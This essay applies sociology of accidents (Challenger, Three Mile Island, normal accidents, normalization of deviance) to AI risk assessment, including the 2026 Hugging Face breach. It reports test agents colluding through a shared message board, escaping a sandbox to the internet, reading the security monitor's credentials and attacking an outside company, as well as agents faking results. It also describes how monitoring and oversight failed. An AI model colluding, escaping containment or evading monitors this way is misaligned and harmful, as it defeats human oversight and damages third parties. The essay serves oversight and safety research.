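The community's reliance on a few funders is a more specific weakness, because a private decision at one of them can affect what many researchers do next. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the community through his foundation's Future Fund, which dissolved the same year when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been the community's largest philanthropic funder. Ozzie Gooen, a regular on the Effective Altruism Forum, learned only afterwards that around mid-2025 it had removed or restructured the team that set priorities among global catastrophic risks. He knew of no public announcement.

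Safety researchers also depend on frontier developers, which employ many of them and control access to the largest models. Their work is therefore open to the same suspicion as other company-funded research. That suspicion alone doesn't show that a safety team's findings are wrong, because the team can make a model both less dangerous and easier to sell.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues got little response on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums. Somebody posted its abstract and introduction, and a reader complained that the main point was hard to find, but nobody discussed the argument. Members do argue about the same issues elsewhere. Some defend their habit of putting numbers on forecasts as unusually honest, while others reply that invented numbers in a simple model only look rigorous. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* criticises the idea that recruiting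 is the best way to contribute, because if everyone only recruited, nobody would do the research.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the AI safety community avoided academia's drawbacks by working outside it, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths too. The choice made some sense, because few academics took the subject seriously at first and companies later built the most important systems. But a community that mostly reviews its own work is slower to learn what outsiders already know.

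### Present harms and future harms

Researchers in AI ethics study harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. According to Roytburg and Miller, some of these researchers accuse the safety community of drawing money, talent and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Engineers complain in turn that AI ethics researchers call for justice without telling programmers what to change.

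The dispute became more public after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial said people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* responds to the editorial, and its title suggests that a large enough danger can deserve attention even if it is unlikely. The two groups disagree about how much attention such a danger deserves, which this argument doesn't settle.

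Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. Yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. A single keyword was enough to count, so this figure probably exaggerates the overlap, but researchers' interests may still overlap more than their collaborations do.

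In 2018, Baum proposed a reconciliation between people worried about present AI and people worried about future AI. He pointed out that both groups want the technology to benefit society, and that they differ more from researchers who build AI purely out of intellectual interest than from each other. He suggested that the two groups work together to change the field's norms, develop techniques that make any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover present and future systems. He expected that emphasising present AI would often help, because more researchers and politicians care about it.

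In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a definition of AI safety that would suit Baum's proposal. Under this definition, AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They note that safety researchers and organisations don't always use the term this way.

Baum's plan works best where the groups need the same tools. A method for finding out why a model gave an answer could expose both a biased loan decision and a hidden plan to deceive. The plan works less well for measures that help only one group, such as a limit on the size of new models, which would do little for someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program. Baum also says little about companies that build AI for profit, which have far more influence now than they did in 2018.

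### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The best evidence concerns public opinion, and it mostly suggests that attention to extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks.

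Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently lower their ratings of immediate harms, which they considered more likely than existential threats throughout. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated immediate harms as 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third, larger experiment showed no such drop.

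These experiments can't settle the dispute about resources. A participant can rate two risks as equally serious, but funders have limited money and parliaments have limited time for debates. No comparable study appears to have traced money or political attention. Such a study would have to establish where the money would otherwise have gone, since a donor who gives to AI safety instead of malaria prevention takes nothing from research on biased hiring software.

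Effective altruism is an example of this displacement. The movement is known for its work on global poverty, but 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of it, now concentrates mostly on AGI. Safety and ethics researchers have more room to grow without taking from each other, since only about 6% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller collected dealt with either subject, even though three of the 12 conferences specialise in them.

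## What can sociology add to the assessment of AI risk?

Harry Collins wants AI researchers to run their field more like gravitational-wave physics. Baum argues that this advice pushes them in the wrong direction, because they have traditionally paid little attention to ethics and social effects and are now struggling to change.

Gravitational-wave physicists have habits worth copying. In September 2010, a few of them secretly added a fake signal to the detectors' data to test whether their colleagues would notice. They did, and spent six months analysing the signal and drafted a paper before learning it was fake. When a real signal arrived in 2015, the physicists checked it for five months before announcing it.

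But Baum is right that AI researchers bear more responsibility than physicists. Physicists who wrongly announce a gravitational wave mainly embarrass themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they harmed a company that was not involved in the test.

Sociologists can help decide how much weight to give to what experts say about such risks. They can also help estimate whether an organisation's staff will follow the rules, whether warnings will reach somebody who can act on them, and whether managers will delay a launch. Neither assessment shows whether a particular model is dangerous, since a company may be testing a harmless model or a dangerous one however careful it is.

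### Weighing expert testimony

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, so anyone who relied only on the managers would have understated the risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

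Nobody has a comparable run of outcomes for advanced AI, so an assessor has to judge the experts in other ways. A simple protocol is to record three things beside each expert's estimate:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Stake: employer, shares, grants, public reputation | Judging whether the expert would have said the same thing regardless of the evidence |
| Past accuracy: earlier forecasts and their outcomes | Measuring the expert's judgement more directly than a job title does |
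| Sources: what the expert has seen first-hand, and whose opinions they rely on | Avoiding counting one observation several times |

The assessor should also include informed outsiders, because people with the same training may overlook the same things. Baum takes the success of several of Hubert Dreyfus's arguments as evidence that outside critics should be heard. One critic's success is weak evidence about outsiders in general, but Sarma and colleagues also recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. They would rather find out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values than press them to agree. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

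Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician, developed a more formal way to use past accuracy. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the assessor knows the answers or soon will. For each question, they give a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the answer. On the question that matters, the assessor then gives more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow and contained the right answer about 90% of the time. Scientists used this method to advise the authorities on the Caribbean island of Montserrat after its volcano began erupting in 1995.

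The method needs test questions that resemble the question being forecast, and Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of human-level AI have few resolved forecasts to learn from. Next year's benchmark scores would be convenient to use, but someone who predicts them well may have no idea how a company will respond when an agent escapes from a test.

First-hand experience can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research comes from researchers at frontier developers, who have reasons to emphasise the speed-up. People without such reasons can misjudge the effect too. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

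### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger accident for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers meant for hot gas never to damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, the gas burned one of the rings. Engineers studied the damage, decided the joint still had a margin of safety, and let the flights continue. Later flights damaged more rings, some of them more severely. Each time, the engineers found grounds for accepting the damage, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment.

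Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People in an organisation accept one departure from their own standards, then a slightly larger one, until the departures seem normal.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because cold might stiffen the rings. The coldest previous launch had been at 12°C, and the forecast was far below that. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was patchy because gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

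Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers followed the agency's rules when they decided to launch Challenger. She had expected to confirm the usual account, in which they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Pressure to launch mattered mainly because it had shaped what everyone considered normal. If she is right, an inspector who only checked whether staff were following procedures would have passed NASA, and would have needed to compare current practice with the original design standard to find the problem. Engineers were normally supposed to show that a launch was safe, but on the evening before this one they had to show that it was unsafe.

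NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, although the design didn't allow for it, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators drew on Vaughan's work. The Columbia accident is better evidence for her theory than Challenger, because she had published the theory before Columbia was lost.

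### Three Mile Island and the aircraft carriers

The American sociologist Charles Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps that helped cool the reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but staff had left their valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean the valve was closed. Their instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

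In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly coupled and interact in complex ways that operators can't foresee. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to another, leaving little time to intervene. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system works, though they may be rare. Extra safeguards don't necessarily help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

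Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disagreed. They studied organisations that seemed to run hazardous systems with very few accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that training was constant, people checked each other's work, and authority passed in an emergency to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck can halt flight operations.

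The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near misses with American nuclear weapons. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before take-off. Sagan thought that the near misses favoured Perrow, since a safeguard had created the danger. Defenders of the other theory could reply that the officer did stop the planes.

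### Ten weeks of warnings

The breach of Hugging Face gives both theories a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes these events:

- **May:** Agents began leaving each other messages on a shared software service. Towards the end of the month, an internal team noticed this, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
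- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board in a test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had made the service crash, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't grasp the importance of the message board.
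- **7 July:** The cybersecurity tests resumed, and a day later agents were on the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack.

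Some of this looks like normalization of deviance. For weeks, staff saw agents doing forbidden things and let the tests continue. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing, industry-wide problem, and people may stop being alarmed by something they see constantly. But on 5 July staff treated the agents' behaviour as a security incident and tried to repair the damage, which is different from deciding it was acceptable. They also had only weeks to get used to it, whereas the shuttle engineers had more than four years.

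Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, fits better. It means that a large organisation's division of work can keep information from people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. One of OpenAI's teams saw the message board in May, and in July the leaders in charge of incident response still hadn't understood what it meant.

Perrow's theory also has some support. OpenAI had provided the software service partly so that agents could install programs without connecting directly to the internet, and the agents used it to get out. But the system wasn't tightly coupled in his sense. Three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the attack, so people had time to step in. Unlike the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, the agents also searched for other weaknesses and told each other what they had found, which made a combination of flaws that would rarely occur by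 chance much more likely.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the accident was avoidable, which counts against Perrow's theory. Under the protocol for weighing experts, the claim calls for some caution because OpenAI has a stake in showing that it has fixed the problem, wrongly trusted its earlier controls, and is relying on its own analysis. METR and Redwood could have been informed outside judges, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. The claim is plausible, but nobody independent appears to have checked it.

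OpenAI has also changed its rules in a way that the Berkeley researchers would probably like. When a serious alert comes in, the people on call can end the experiment, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof back on whoever wants to continue. The rule will work only if staff are willing to use it the week before a launch, and if false alarms don't become so common that everyone learns to dismiss alerts without checking them.

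There is little published evidence about OpenAI's culture. METR and Redwood had three people on site for a total of six days. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation, excluded its own investigation process from it, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their wording, though they stand by their conclusions. In its own report, OpenAI discusses technical lessons and says that a review of its processes is still under way. Neither report explains why the on-call staff let the test run in June, or whether a deadline had anything to do with it.

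California's attorney general offered an explanation when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's claim, but the case could bring out internal documents that would help to test it.

### Pauses and a dropped pledge

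OpenAI stopped training and using the research model that drove the attack on 25 July. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had paused some of its other training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its report on the breach. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real systems during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

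These pauses are weak evidence that companies don't always put speed first, because they came after accidents, when even a reckless company might stop. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Managers apparently acted on this warning before the model reached the public. However, they were under unusual scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. We therefore can't tell from this case how managers would treat the same warning under less scrutiny.

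In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic changed the rule openly instead of drifting away from it, so this isn't normalization of deviance. Critics could object to the new policy as soon as it came out, whereas few people outside the shuttle programme knew about the damaged O-rings.

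For somebody estimating risk, though, a company that rewrites an inconvenient rule may be no safer than one that ignores it. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after giving up the promise. Written pledges are therefore a rough guide to what a company will do, and an assessor should assign some probability to the company changing them when they become burdensome.

### Two safeguards and one deadline

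An assessor can account for an organisation's behaviour in a risk estimate by asking what could make several safeguards fail together. Suppose a company has two safeguards against an AI agent escaping: a barrier that blocks the internet and a monitor that alerts staff. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a deadline that made people rush both. The shared cause disables both safeguards 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. Each also fails by itself 8% of the time, and these separate failures coincide 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time. The chance that both fail is therefore

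0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%

The same method gives the other figures in this table, which are just as illustrative:

| Safeguards | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1% |
| Two | A tenth | 1.8% |
| Two | A fifth | 2.6% |
| Two | Half | 5.3% |
| Three | None | 0.1% |
| Three | A fifth | 2.1% |

If failures are independent, adding a third safeguard that fails 10% of the time makes a system ten times safer. If a fifth of failures have a common cause, adding it only lowers the risk that all the safeguards fail from 2.6% to 2.1%. Halving the share of failures with a common cause, from a fifth to a tenth, helps more than adding the third safeguard. Surveys of experts have the same weakness, since adding respondents helps little if they all make the same mistake.

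OpenAI now calls for several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. In the July incidents, agents that got into its internal systems also read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool, so a single intrusion could have threatened both the controls that block agents and the monitoring that detects them. Security engineers can find technical connections like this one, while a sociologist would look for social ones, such as whether the same team built both safeguards, who could postpone the deadline, and whether everyone had assumed that agents wouldn't cooperate. Nobody has published a measurement of the shared fraction at an AI company, so the calculation shows why the fraction matters but not how large it is.

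### Few cases, explained afterwards

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that the breach of Hugging Face wasn't isolated, but not how often such behavior occurs, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests passed without trouble. A company that looks harder for incidents will also find more of them, and may seem more dangerous than a rival that doesn't look.

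The alert of 27 June looks like an obvious warning in hindsight. To judge whether the staff should have recognised it, one would need to see all the alerts they dismissed that month, including those they were right to dismiss. Investigators can also disagree about what happened. OpenAI thinks the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online, whereas METR and Redwood think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

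Both theories of accidents can easily be made to fit whatever happens. After an accident, Perrow's supporters can blame complexity, and his critics can say that the organisation wasn't one of the reliable ones. If nothing goes wrong, his supporters can credit luck and his critics can credit good management. A fair test would be to rate several AI companies in advance, for instance on how well they pass warnings upwards, and then compare how many serious incidents each one has. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so this could take many years.

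Vaughan could work through more than 100,000 pages of NASA documents because a presidential commission had investigated the accident. No sociologist has comparable access to an AI company. There may also be too many records for people to read. METR and Redwood delegated much of their analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Collins has warned against "the Surrender", his term for deferring too readily to computers, but the investigators had little choice because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only a few days on site.

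### Are the promised evaluators in place?

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely done so with one team, and OpenAI had begun a narrower pilot.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customers' data, legally privileged matters and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals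 were justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although those examiners work for the government and METR is there by invitation.

Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

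On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

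Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and the published terms support his argument. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell the public when OpenAI refuses.

These limits matter most for studying culture. Baum explains that a sociologist doing fieldwork is in effect the scientific instrument, taking part in a group until they can make the same everyday judgements as its members. That is hard without reading messages or chatting freely with colleagues. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on its models. Yet the four organisations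 at OpenAI are there mainly to examine models, training and monitoring. Evaluators would learn more about whether the company heeds warnings if they could follow an alert from the monitor to the meeting where somebody decided what to do about it.

Anonymous staff surveys could cover many more people. A surveyor might describe the alert of 27 June without naming it and ask employees whether they would stop the test, whether their manager would support them, and what they think their colleagues would do. If most would stop it but expected little support, the company could easily fix that problem by telling them the result. The surveyor would have to be independent and repeat the questions both just before launches and in calmer months, since people may answer differently under pressure.

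People may not do what they say they would, so a company could also run a drill modeled on the physicists' fake signal. A few people would plant convincing signs of an escaping agent, tell nobody else, and record how long it took for someone with authority to stop the test. OpenAI already plans automated checks of its technical controls, and a drill like this would also test how people respond.

Employees also need a safe way to report what they see. American pilots have had one since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses for the aviation regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so the regulator learns about dangers that pilots would otherwise keep to themselves.

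OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But employees who are unsure whether they may talk to an evaluator will probably say less, even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. A written rule on what they may tell evaluators, and a way to appeal to someone outside the company, would remove much of that doubt.
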